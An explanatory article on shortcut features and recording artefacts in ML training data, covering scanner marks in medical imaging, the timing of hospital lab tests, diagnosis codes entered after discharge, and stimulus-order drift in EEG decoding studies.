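# Detecting shortcut features and recording artefacts in large training datasets

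## How shortcuts and recording artefacts enter a dataset

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that a model relies on and that predicts the label in the available data but not where the model will be used. The label is the answer the model learns to give, such as "pneumonia" for a chest scan, and a feature is anything in the input that can help produce it. Training rewards only agreement with the labels, so it doesn't favour a sign of pneumonia over a sign of the hospital that treats most of the pneumonia patients. Large datasets contain many signs of the second kind because most such datasets are by-products of other work, such as treating patients or running a network.

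### Terms

The *recording process* is everything that determines the content of a record: who takes the measurement, what they measure, when and with which equipment, and how they store and label the result. A *recording artefact* is a trace that this process leaves in the data, such as the typical contrast of one make of scanner. A *timing artefact* is a recording artefact carried by times, order, intervals or dates. For example, biologists have long known that in gene-expression experiments, the date on which a laboratory processed its samples can separate the disease groups better than the genes do. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) compares the artefacts in hospital data to this "batch effect". An *environment* is a part of the data that comes from one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one month or one network.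 A *proxy feature* predicts the label only because it correlates with something else that does.

These categories overlap but are not the same. A scanner's contrast is an artefact whether or not it predicts anything, and it does no harm if sick and healthy patients are spread across the scanners in the same proportions. A proxy can work well if the correlation behind it holds wherever the model is used. Some shortcuts don't come from the recording process at all. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that uses the background to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, so the correlation exists in the world and not only in the photographs. The paper calls such correlations world-induced and distinguishes them from sampling-induced correlations,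 which arise because the dataset is a distorted view of the world. It adds that the task determines which features are relevant: if the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the right feature to use. Under the paper's definition, a spurious correlation becomes a shortcut only when a model uses it.

*Data leakage* is the related term that causes most confusion. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between inputs and target created by how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. Their survey found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Several of their eight types of leakage describe shortcuts under another name. One is the use of illegitimate features, as in their example of a model that predicts high blood pressure from a list of drugs that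 includes treatments for it. The prescription is a proxy for a diagnosis that a doctor has already made. Other types concern the test set, which may contain data older than the training data or come from a different population than the one the researchers make claims about.

Leakage is a fault in a claim about a model's performance, whereas a shortcut is a fault in what the model relies on. Copies of the same scan in both the training set and the test set cause leakage, even if the model has learned no shortcut. A model can also rely on a shortcut without any leakage, for example when developers test it at a new hospital and publish the poor result.

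### Two causes of one record

A scan reflects both the patient's disease and the recording process, and the label can depend on either. Jones and Glocker (2025) formalise this in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. An underlying condition that is not directly observed causes one part of the image, and another attribute of the patient causes another part. The label is a possibly noisy reflection of the condition. Jones and Glocker mainly consider attributes such as sex or race, but the hospital or scanner can play the same role. They call the data unbiased if the second part of the image adds no information about the label once the part caused by the condition is known.

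Differences between patient groups can enter a medical imaging dataset through referral, access to care or labelling. Inconsistent referral rules may send patients in one place for an ultrasound scan at a later stage of their illness, so the same disease looks different there. One group may have the disease more often because it has poorer access to care. A language model that extracts labels from radiologists' reports may do this worse for reports in one language than in another. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) makes a related distinction between acquisition shift, in which the scanner, resolution or protocol changes the image, and annotation shift, in which the annotators' policy or experience changes the label.

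### Two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, and 80% of A's scans are positive for some disease, compared with 10% of B's. The scanners at each hospital leave a faint mark on the scans, as real scanners do. A rule based only on which mark a scan has would label every scan from A "positive" and every scan from B "negative".

| Hospital | Positive scans | Negative scans | Answer from the mark | Correct |
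|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | always "positive" | 800 |
| B | 100 | 900 | always "negative" | 900 |
| C (new) | 500 | 500 | always "positive" | 500 |

On the scans from hospitals A and B together, the rule gets 1,700 of 2,000 right, or 85%. Always answering "negative" would get 1,100 right, or 55%. At hospital C, all the scans look like A's and half the patients have the disease, so the rule does no better than chance and gets 50% right.

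Few models would look at the mark alone, but a model that also reads the anatomy can still go wrong, even if it weighs both correctly for A and B. Such a model might receive a scan whose anatomy is three times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones. At A, sick patients outnumber healthy ones four to one, so the probability of disease is still 57%. At C the correct probability is 25%, but the model treats the scan as one of A's and answers "positive".

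Using the hospital to predict disease is clearly a mistake at hospital C. But if the model only ever serves A and B, and their patients stay the same, the hospital is sound information about how likely the disease is. More generally, Jones and Glocker point out that when test data have the same distribution as training data, removing information that helps predict the label can only worsen performance. To call a feature a shortcut, we therefore need to show separately that it predicts the label, that the model uses it, and that using it is wrong for the model's intended task.

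### Why a random test set misses the problem

The usual safeguard is a held-out test set, a random portion of the data that isn't used for training. A random fifth of the scans contains about 160 positive and 40 negative ones from A, and about 20 positive and 180 negative ones from B. The rule gets 340 of these 400 right, which is again 85%, give or take about two percentage points of sampling noise. A larger test set only reduces the noise, and repeating the split doesn't help, because every random draw reproduces the same link between hospital and label. The test measures how well the model will do on more scans from A and B in the same proportions, not how well it will do at C.

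Scoring hospitals A and B separately would expose the rule, because it gives every patient at the same hospital the same answer. This requires the dataset to record each patient's hospital and someone to suspect that the hospital matters.

Ong Ly and colleagues compared how models performed on held-out data from the same source and on data from elsewhere, using 13 medical datasets of five kinds, from X-rays to discharge summaries. They scored models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, for which 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.87 on data from the same source and 0.68 on data from elsewhere. The score of a model for detecting COVID-19 fell from 0.99 to 0.64. Testing on held-out data from the same source did not reveal these drops. They may not come entirely from shortcuts, because patients and labelling habits also differ between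 hospitals.

### Why training favours the easy feature

A model can learn a shortcut even when the real signal is also available. The best explanation so far is a proof for a very simple setting. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives this proof for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts a network's weights after each small batch of examples to reduce its error.

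Each example is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is *y* = −*x*₁*x*₂, which is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they agree. This is the exclusive or (XOR), so neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number, *x*₃, equals the label in a majority of the examples (a share 1 − λ) and is the opposite of the label in the remaining minority (a share λ). The other numbers are noise. A network that uses only *x*₃ misclassifies every minority example and no others.

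At the start of training, when all weights are small, learning depends on how each number correlates with the label. The average product with *y* is 1 − 2λ for *x*₃ and zero for *x*₁ and *x*₂. The weight on *x*₃ quickly takes the useful sign and then grows exponentially. The XOR component grows at a similar multiplicative rate, but the constant term that starts its growth is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, so it lags far behind.

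The network's early reliance on *x*₃ then persists because of the logistic loss, the error measure in the proof. Under this loss, an example changes the weights less as the network becomes more confidently right about it. Once the network uses *x*₃ to classify the majority examples by a wide margin, they hardly change the weights. The minority examples could still teach it XOR, but there are too few of them to matter. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as *d* grows, even with about as many examples as would suffice to learn XOR if *x*₃ were absent.

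The full theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log *d*, so that exceptions to the shortcut become very rare as *d* grows. In the two-hospital example, the exceptions are the 200 healthy patients at A and the 100 sick ones at B, so λ is 0.15, which is far too large. For a constant λ, only the early phase of the proof still holds. In simulations with *d* = 100 and enough exceptions, the network did learn XOR later on, although a separate group of neurons still encoded the shortcut. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, the XOR component grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.44 for λ = 0.15 and 0.09 for λ = 0.01, so recovery is slower when exceptions are rarer. The analysis also assumes a two-layer network, binary data, a fresh batch at every step, and one shortcut competing with one signal, whereas a real medical model is deeper, trains on the same scans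 many times, and is exposed to many cues.

Networks do not always prefer shortcuts. Their preference also depends on how strong the shortcut is relative to the real feature. In the toy linear model of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the shortcut prevails when its strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the strength of the real feature, where α is the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. With the hospitals' 85%, the mark would have to be about 1.4 times as strong as the sign of disease. The training method matters as well. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a pixel that indicated the label to images of handwritten digits and compared SGD with Muon, a newer and faster method. SGD learns features one after another, strongest first, while Muon learns them together. SGD relied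 on the digit for longer when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright.

Collecting more data, the usual remedy for shortcuts, can either reduce or increase a model's reliance on them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the model that needs the fewest bits in total. Each model needs a fixed number of bits to describe it, plus some extra bits for each label it predicts imperfectly. With few examples, the fixed number dominates, so a crude shortcut gives the smallest total. With more examples, the extra bits add up, and a more complex model that predicts better gives a smaller total. With more still, the smallest total may come from learning complicated signatures of each environment, which fail in a new one. In experiments on digits with misleading colours and watermarks, the dataset sizes at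 which trained networks switched features closely matched the predicted sizes (a correlation of 0.976). The features in these experiments were cleanly separable, which real ones seldom are, but the result is still evidence against relying on dataset size alone to remove the effect of recording artefacts.

### What "no ground truth" can mean

People who look for shortcuts often complain that they have no ground truth, which can mean different things. Often they lack *shortcut labels*, annotations of whether an example contains a given shortcut. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, note that the misleading attribute is typically unknown, while a well-known family of remedies assumes that somebody has recorded it. In the two-hospital case, the scans would have no hospital column.

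A team may know exactly which shortcut it is worried about but have no test data without it. Outside data do not always help, because they may contain the same shortcut, as *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns.

The worst case is when the recording process itself produced the task labels. If doctors at one hospital overlook a quarter of their sick patients, the dataset lists those patients as healthy, and a model that makes the same mistake scores well. Jones and Glocker simulated this by marking 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative and then testing on the correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the group was hard to recognise from the images, but when it was easy to recognise, the models did worse on the mislabelled group because they could learn a separate rule for it. Scores computed against the faulty labels would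 not have shown this. The data alone also cannot show which causal account is correct, because opposing accounts can fit them equally well.

### Two basic tests

A *partial-input baseline* is a model given only part of the input, a part that should not be enough for the task. If the model beats chance, that part predicts the label. Ong Ly and colleagues built such baselines by shuffling the pixels of each scan, or the letters and words of each text, until no expert could read them. Models trained on the scrambled data still reached an average AUROC of 0.73, but only 0.52 on scrambled data from elsewhere, so most of the cues they had learned were specific to the original data source. The method can overstate the problem, because overall brightness or signal strength may carry some real medical information. For heart recordings, it predicted an AUROC of 0.52 at a new site, where the actual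 figure was 0.70. A baseline also doesn't show whether a model given the full input uses the same cue.

An *occlusion test* checks whether a model depends on a particular feature. The tester removes, randomises or replaces the feature and measures how the model's performance changes. Marty and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time across their test images, which broke its link with the label but kept its overall frequency the same. A large drop in performance means that the model depends on the feature. A small drop is harder to interpret, because if a mark and the scan's brightness both reveal the hospital, a model that loses one can still use the other.

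## The timing of laboratory tests in hospital records

An electronic health record stores each laboratory test result with the time the test was ordered. The result describes the patient's body, while the time depends on the recording process, including when a doctor saw the patient, how worried the doctor was, and which clinics were open. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared how well the result and the timing predict whether a patient is alive three years later. When a test helped with the prediction at all, its timing usually helped more than its result. Whether the timing of a test is a shortcut feature depends on where a hospital uses the predictive model and for what purpose.

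### The Boston study

The study covers 669,452 patients treated at Brigham and Women's Hospital or Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2005 and July 2006. It excludes patients over 89 or of unknown age or sex. Agniel and colleagues examined all 272 types of laboratory test, other than HIV tests, that had a numeric result and that at least 1,000 patients had that year. For each patient and type of test, they picked one order at random from the year and looked up the previous order of the same type, going back as far as 2001. The outcome was whether the record listed the patient as alive on 27 July 2009. This is a rough measure, because the hospitals learned of deaths mainly by matching patients' details against a federal list, and the data contained no dates of death.

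The team split each test into two sets of variables. The result variables are the measured value and the flag that marks a value as abnormally high or low. The process variables are the hour and weekday of the order and, for patients who had taken the same test before, the number of hours since that earlier test. Models for pairs of tests also include the variables of the earlier test.

To compare the two sets, the team used generalised additive models, a kind of regression that can fit a curve to a variable instead of a straight line. In outline, the process model is

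log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*(age, sex, race) + *f*₁(hour) + *f*₂(weekday) + *f*₃(interval),

where *p* is the probability of survival and the data determine the shape of each *f*. Curves are useful here because risk can rise at both ends of a scale, as it does for very low and very high white blood cell counts. The result model has terms for the value and the flag in place of the three *f*s, and the joint model has all five. A base model with only age, sex and race shows whether the test adds anything. In the terms of the previous section, the process model is a partial-input baseline, since it predicts survival from the order without the result.

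### How much the timing predicts

Whether a patient had a test at all correlated with survival for 233 of the 272 types of test (86%), after adjustment for age, sex and race and with a strict significance threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. Patients who had the test were more likely to die than those who did not for 211 of these types, and more likely to survive for the other 22. The smaller group includes cholesterol and prostate tests, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

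The team fitted models to pairs of consecutive tests for 210 types of laboratory test. For 36 types, neither the timing nor the results improved on the base model. Of the remaining 174, the timing predicted survival better than the results for 118 (68%), and the results predicted it better for 56. A model that used both was better than either alone for 127 types, so timing and results mostly carry different information.

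The figure of 118 owes a good deal to the interval, which exists only for patients who have had the same test twice. When Agniel and colleagues used a single test, the value and the hour were about level:

| Best single predictor (besides age, sex and race) | One test | Two consecutive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result | 106 | 56 |
| High or low flag | 20 | 12 |
| Hour of the order | 104 | 47 |
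| Weekday of the order | 14 | 7 |
| Interval between the tests | – | 76 |
| None of these | 4 | 12 |
| *Types of test* | *248* | *210* |

A doctor who repeats a test within hours usually has a reason to worry, which would explain why the interval predicts so well. For 56 of 70 types of test, timing was also better than results at predicting whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

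These comparisons favour timing in one respect. Each model uses a single type of test and leaves out the patient's diagnoses, drugs and medical history, so the hour of one blood test can stand in for much of what the doctor knew. A model given this information directly would probably gain less from the hour. Agniel and colleagues deliberately made the models crude to show what happens when somebody uses raw records without thinking about how they arose. Their results establish that timing predicts survival, but not how much a full clinical model would rely on it.

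### A normal result at four in the morning

White blood cell counts show how timing can outweigh a result. About a third of the patients had this test during the year. A low count can mean bone marrow failure or the effects of cancer treatment, and a high one infection or leukaemia. Ignoring the time of the order, the results predict what a doctor would expect: 94.3% of patients with a normal count survived, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. The order reverses when the normal counts come from an unusual hour and the abnormal ones from a usual hour:

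| Comparison | Normal count | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal at 4 am, abnormal at 4 pm | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Normal on Sunday, abnormal on Wednesday | 87.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Normal less than a day after the previous test, abnormal at least a year after it | 78.9% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal count at 4 am were about twice as likely to die as patients with a low count at 4 pm (14.6% against 7.0%). Agniel and colleagues' explanation is that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so needing a count at that hour suggests illness even when the result is normal.

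Early-morning tests come far more often from inpatients, who are sicker on average. When the team took clinical setting into account, it explained some of the link between the hour of a test and survival, but not all of it. Setting may explain more than their comparison suggests, because they grouped outpatient clinics with emergency departments. Few clinics draw blood at 4 am, so the night-time tests in that group probably come from emergency departments.

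Hospital routine also affects when blood is tested. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review, explains that staff collect many blood samples in the early morning so that the results are ready for doctors' rounds three or four hours later. Some tests at 4 am are therefore routine, while others are ordered out of concern for the patient, and the hour alone doesn't distinguish them. Some blood values also rise and fall over the day for biological reasons. The review describes a 24-hour pattern in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of the sicker patients.

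### When timing is a legitimate signal

Agniel and colleagues object to calling such effects "data quality problems or noise". They argue that an order at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, most of which never enters the record. They suggest that researchers with insurance data, which often lack test results, could guess which results were abnormal from how soon a doctor repeated the test. They also warn that a survival model built on timing might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, and that developers should update it as practice changes.

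Keeping the hour of the test is sound for a model that stays in one hospital with a stable workflow. The hour is then a proxy feature whose correlation with survival continues to hold, so dropping it would throw away information. The hour has no effect on the patient's health, so moving night-time tests to the afternoon would not improve survival, but a prediction can rest on a correlation.

A change in hospital workflow can suddenly weaken the correlation between the time of a blood test and the risk of death. Suppose that 1,000 patients a year have blood taken at 4 am because a doctor is worried about them, and that 150 of them die. The hospital then moves its morning rounds earlier, so 4,000 other inpatients, of whom 200 die, also have their routine blood draws at 4 am. Now 5,000 patients have a test at 4 am and 350 of them die, or 7%. No patient's health has changed, but a model that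 uses the old rate of 15% predicts 750 deaths, more than twice the actual number.

The model's own advice can have a similar effect. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of models that predict bloodstream infections, notes that clinicians may adapt their decisions to a model in use and so change which data are missing. For example, if a low risk score leads a doctor to skip the next blood test, the gap since the last test grows. A long gap used to be a sign of good health, so the score falls further even though nobody has examined the patient. And if the hospital automatically orders a test for every patient above some score, the order no longer shows that a doctor was worried.

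Even when the workflow is stable, the value of the signal depends on who receives the prediction. An insurer estimating next year's costs can benefit from a signal that reflects doctors' worries. A doctor who wants a second opinion gains little from a warning based on their own decision to order a test at 4 am. A model that relies on this signal could score very well and still miss the patients who most need a warning, those whose decline nobody has noticed.

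### Whether timing transfers between hospitals

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026), a preprint about predicting deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The records come from MIMIC, which covers a single institution, and eICU, which covers more than 200 hospitals. Pike first built a model from the latest measurements, then added summaries of how each measurement changed over time, and finally added "observation patterns", meaning how often and when staff took the measurements. The main score is log loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what actually happened.

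The summaries of change over time helped wherever Pike tested them. In eICU, they reduced the log loss of a model trained on MIMIC by 0.0145. The effect of adding observation patterns was smaller and depended on the direction of transfer:

| Trained on | Tested on | Change in log loss from observation patterns |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, earlier years | MIMIC, later years | −0.0056 |
| MIMIC, earlier years | eICU | +0.0011 (no clear effect) |
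| eICU | other eICU hospitals | −0.0040 |
| eICU | MIMIC, earlier years | −0.0054 |
| eICU | MIMIC, later years | −0.0038 |

When Pike weighted eICU hospitals equally, rather than patients, the observation patterns measurably harmed the model from MIMIC (+0.0034). Adding the later MIMIC patients to the training data brought no clear benefit in eICU. Yet a model trained on eICU kept its advantage at MIMIC even when Pike cut its training set to the size of the original MIMIC one. Plausibly, a model trained at one institution learns that institution's habits, while a model trained at many can learn what frequent measurement means more generally. Pike favours this explanation but notes that the two collections also differ in their patients, clinical practices and definitions, so the study can't isolate the effect of diversity. Pike also added the tests from eICU to MIMIC to the study plan later.

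Pike's further experiments come close to an occlusion test. He kept about a quarter of each eICU patient's measurements, choosing the same number either at random or so that they were spread across the 48 hours. Spreading them out improved log loss by 0.043 for the model with observation patterns, but by only 0.007 for the model without those patterns. This is good evidence that the first model depends on when staff take measurements, although changing which measurements are kept also changes the medical information it receives.

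Retraining on records with fewer measurements partly fixed the problem. In models that Pike trained within eICU, observation patterns made predictions worse after he randomly removed three quarters of the measurements from the test records (+0.0050). When he also removed three quarters from the training records, observation patterns improved predictions again (−0.0041). However, the retrained model did worse on complete records, so a hospital would need to know which measurement conditions to expect.

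Pike cites two more studies from 2026. In one, features of this kind made models for predicting deaths from sepsis transfer less well, and in the other, they added little to predictions of kidney injury. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) proposes modelling the observation process explicitly, with a neural network that learns to predict the patient's outcome together with the times between observations and which values are missing. According to the paper, this makes predictions more transportable where clinical practice is likely to change.

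Missing laboratory results raise the same problem as test times. In intensive care, nurses are expected to record a temperature every hour, so an hour without one is a gap in the record, whereas a missing laboratory result often means only that nobody ordered the test. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a 2026 review, recommends giving the model information about which results are missing, since this typically improves its predictions. It also warns that a model's performance can depend as much on clinicians' ordering behaviour as on patients' physiology. Developers would need to train such a model on earlier years and test it on later ones to find out whether it will keep working, but none of the ten studies in the review did this.

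Ordering behaviour also affects which patients enter a study. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the first, healthiest class. Keeping only well-documented patients therefore selects for sicker ones. This happened when a 2026 sepsis study, *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index*, tested its model at a second hospital. The main analysis excluded 394 of the 722 eligible patients there, nearly all because they had too few test results. Those who remained were sicker and more likely to die.

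### How recorded times go wrong

Recorded times can be wrong, although the argument so far has assumed they are correct. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* (Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues, 2022) reviews the many ways this happens. Hospital devices often keep their own time, and one investigation of more than 1,700 clocks and 1,300 medical devices at four hospitals found inaccurate timekeeping throughout. People also consult different clocks. In a survey about emergencies, half the clinicians relied on the wall clock and 46% on their own timepieces.

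Late charting is a separate source of error. Staff treating a patient can't write everything down as it happens, so they fill in the record afterwards and estimate the times from memory. They also tend to round to multiples of five, ten or fifteen minutes. In a study of patients who needed a breathing tube after a cardiac arrest, 7% of the insertions appeared to happen zero minutes after the arrest, because the researchers had rounded all intervals down to the minute. Software can also introduce errors. If a database stores a missing time as zero, a program may interpret it as midnight, which would add false night-time tests to an analysis like the Boston one.

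Random errors of a few minutes would hardly affect a model that uses the hour of the day. Errors that depend on the patient or the department are more dangerous because they can themselves become timing artefacts. For instance, nurses have more to do for sicker patients and may chart their care later and less exactly. Among 137 emergency departments in England and Wales, rounded times were more common where staff recorded them by hand. A model given the minutes could therefore learn something about the department, much as it could identify a hospital from a scanner's mark.

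Simple checks find some of these errors. An Australian drug and alcohol service searched its database for admissions that began after they ended and found 834 among 9,379 admissions. Such checks miss times that are wrong but plausible. Timing artefacts also remain after anonymisation. To protect patients, the curators of MIMIC-III shifted each patient's dates by a different random amount, but preserved the time of day, the weekday and roughly the season. Analysts can still find the effects of night and weekend tests, but they can't tell which patients were in the hospital on the same busy day.

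### Codes entered after discharge

The most damaging timing error involves information recorded only after the outcome. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that hospitals typically assign diagnosis codes for billing after the patient has gone home, so the codes don't show when a doctor made the diagnosis. Procedure codes can also enter the system late, sometimes at the end of the stay. However, a dataset may list all these codes as properties of the admission, next to the patient's age and first blood test.

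A hypothetical model is meant to predict, on the day of admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. Of the 1,000 patients in its training data, 100 died. Coders later entered a code for cardiac arrest for 60 of those who died and 9 of those who survived. The code looks like an excellent predictor in this dataset, because 87% of patients with it died (60 of 69), compared with 4.3% of those without it (40 of 931).

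On the ward, no new patient has the code yet. A model that relied on it alone would give every patient a risk of 4.3%, when the true average is 10%, and would identify none of the patients who are going to die. The code is an illegitimate feature in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense.

The choice of patients can also leak information. If researchers building a model for heart patients select them by their discharge codes, they use information that a doctor doesn't have at admission. Albu and colleagues recommend defining the group by what the hospital knows at the time of the first prediction, such as the reason for admission. They also warn against predictions made too close to the event. A model may appear to predict death when staff disconnect a ventilator, but by then the family may already have decided to end treatment.

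Their remedy for late entries is to extract two times for each item where they differ: when the event happened and when somebody recorded it. The event time should define the outcome. For example, the onset of a kidney injury should depend on when a nurse took the blood sample, not on when the laboratory reported the result. The recording time also matters for the model's inputs, because a prediction made at noon can use only what was in the system by noon. With both times, a developer can reconstruct the record as it stood at any moment and compare the model's performance on it with its performance on the finished record. Testing the model on a later year or at another hospital may not reveal the leak, because coders will have added their codes to those records too by the time researchers extract them.

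## Stimulus order in brain-recording datasets

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In a brain-decoding study, volunteers look at pictures during an EEG recording, and a model then has to identify what kind of picture a person was looking at from a short stretch of the recording. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported 82.9% accuracy on 40 kinds of object, where guessing would give 2.5%. They reported that earlier work had reached 29% and had never covered more than 12 kinds. Researchers at Purdue University then argued that the model had mostly learned to detect when in the session a stretch was recorded, which indicated the kind of object because each kind was shown in its own part of the session. A developer can delete the time of a test from a hospital record, where it has its own column, but in an EEG recording the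 time is part of the signal.

### How drift reveals the class

The voltage at an electrode changes quickly as the brain responds to a picture, but it also drifts slowly, for example because the electrical state of the skin changes. Signals recorded a few seconds apart therefore resemble each other more than signals recorded ten minutes apart, whatever the person is looking at.

Spampinato and colleagues used a *block design*. They showed each of six people 50 pictures of one class in a row, each for half a second, then a black screen for ten seconds, then 50 pictures of the next class. Each class appeared in only one block. In a *rapid-event design*, pictures of different classes appear in random order.

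In a block design, each class is shown in its own 25-second block, so drift gives all recordings of that class similar voltage levels across the electrodes. Spampinato and colleagues put about 40 of the 50 recordings in each block into the training set and about five into the test set. If the split is random, there is a 97% chance that a test picture from the middle of a block was shown just before or just after a training picture. A model can use the voltage levels to identify a test recording's block, and therefore its class, even if the recording contains no trace of the picture.

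Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, put this into a formula. If a recording *x* carries no information about the class *y* beyond what it reveals about the block *z*, then

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*y* | *z*) p(*z* | *x*),

where the sum runs over all blocks. With one block per class, p(*y* | *z*) is 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, so a model that recognises the block 90% of the time also names the class 90% of the time.

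To test this without any brain activity, Xu and colleagues attached electrodes to ten watermelons and recorded each for more than an hour. They cut the recordings into blocks with the same timing as Spampinato's and assigned a class to each block. A small neural network identified the class with 88.8% accuracy. It scored 69.8% on recordings of people who had been listening to speech, with picture labels similarly assigned. The team also used the layout of an emotion-recognition dataset, in which several blocks share a label. Accuracy on the watermelons was 88.7% when training and test recordings came from the same blocks. It fell to 24.7%, no better than chance, when the team kept whole blocks out of training. That check is impossible with Spampinato's layout, because a model can't learn a class whose only block is in the test set.

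### Recording the same pictures in a different order

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) began the Purdue critique with *Training on the test set?*, for which they reanalysed the published data and made new recordings of one person. The journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, covers six people.

On the original data, an LSTM, the type of recurrent network Spampinato used, reached 93.7% accuracy. A support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler method, reached 94.0%, and a small convolutional network (CNN) reached 97.4%. Li and colleagues then gave the models a single voltage reading per electrode, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen. The LSTM still reached 92.9% and the SVM 90.3%. A single reading from a random moment should reveal little about the brain's response to a picture, which unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds,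 but it is enough to detect a slowly changing voltage level.

For the new recordings, Li and colleagues used the same 2,000 pictures and the same timing, once in blocks and once in random order. They ran every analysis with and without a filter that removes slow changes. Spampinato's paper described such a filter, but its authors told the Purdue group by email that this was a misprint and that they had not applied it. These are the results for the person in the 2018 paper, with chance at 2.5%:

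| Recording and labels | CNN, filtered | SVM, filtered | CNN, unfiltered | SVM, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block design, true classes | 60.5% | 4.5% | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Rapid-event design, true classes | 2.1% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Rapid-event design, one arbitrary label per block | 47.7% | 2.7% | 95.4% | 100.0% |

The bottom row is a control with meaningless labels. The rapid-event session also had 40 blocks of 50 pictures, but each block mixed the classes. Li and colleagues gave all the pictures in a block the same arbitrary label, so the labels indicated only when the person saw a picture, not what it showed. Models that had failed on the true classes did about as well on these labels as on the block design. Video clips of 12 kinds of activity gave the same pattern.

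Two further tests kept the training and test blocks apart. Li and colleagues recorded most of their subjects twice in the block design, with the classes in the same order, then trained on one run and tested on the other. Accuracy fell steeply but stayed above chance without the filter, and fell to chance with it. They recorded one person a third time with the classes in a different order, and accuracy was again at chance. A model that recognised the brain's response to dogs should have done so wherever the dogs came in the session.

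In the other test, models trained on five people from Spampinato's own data all scored around 3% on the sixth. This is weaker evidence, because EEG signals differ so much between people that even a model of genuine responses might fail on a new person. Filtering the original data reduced accuracy less: the LSTM dropped from 93% to about 30%, which is still twelve times chance.

### Random codes in place of brain signals

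Spampinato and colleagues also used their EEG data to build an image classifier. Their EEG model turned each recording into a code of 128 numbers. They trained a second model to predict that code from the picture alone, and presented the result as computer vision driven by brain signals.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with random codes instead of EEG-derived ones. They drew one code for each of the 40 classes, added noise to make 300 variants per class (one for each simulated person and picture), and averaged over the six simulated people. A linear model predicted these codes from the output of a standard image network with a mean squared error of 0.55, while Spampinato's errors ranged from 0.62 to 7.63. On 30 classes from another image collection, a classifier scored 95.9% with the random codes and 94.9% with the image network's output. Spampinato's figures for a different image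 network were 89.7% with the EEG-derived codes and 92.6% without them.

The original group, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, replied to the critique with *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They object that the size of the error means little unless the scale of the codes is known, and that random codes work because Li and colleagues built them to separate the classes. They argue that random codes could also replace the features of a good image network, and that this would not show the network had learned nothing about images. They add that they never claimed the EEG codes improved accuracy.

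This is a fair objection to any claim that the random codes prove the EEG codes contain nothing from the brain's response to pictures. But the experiment does show that passing the test isn't evidence of such a response, because any code that separates the classes will pass, including one that separates them by drift.

### The original group's reply

Palazzo and colleagues concede that drift inflated the 82.9% accuracy. With proper filtering, their old model reached at most 21.8%, but a newer one, EEG-ChannelNet, reached 48.8% using only fast activity between 55 and 95 cycles per second. They argue that slow drift can't explain a result based on such fast activity, and that the result must largely reflect what people saw.

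Palazzo and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from the ten-second black screens between blocks. A model that recognises when a signal was recorded should assign a blank stretch to the class shown just before or just after it. They gave their trained models 5,184 such stretches and counted either neighbour as correct, so chance was 5%. The models scored between 3.8% and 9.1%.

They also made rapid-event recordings of their own. Accuracy on the true classes was at chance, as at Purdue. But with arbitrary block labels, their models reached only 5.1% to 11.4%, far below the figures from Purdue. (The paper puts chance at 2.5%, but 1,000 pictures in blocks of 50 make 20 blocks, which would put it at 5% and make the effect of drift smaller still.)

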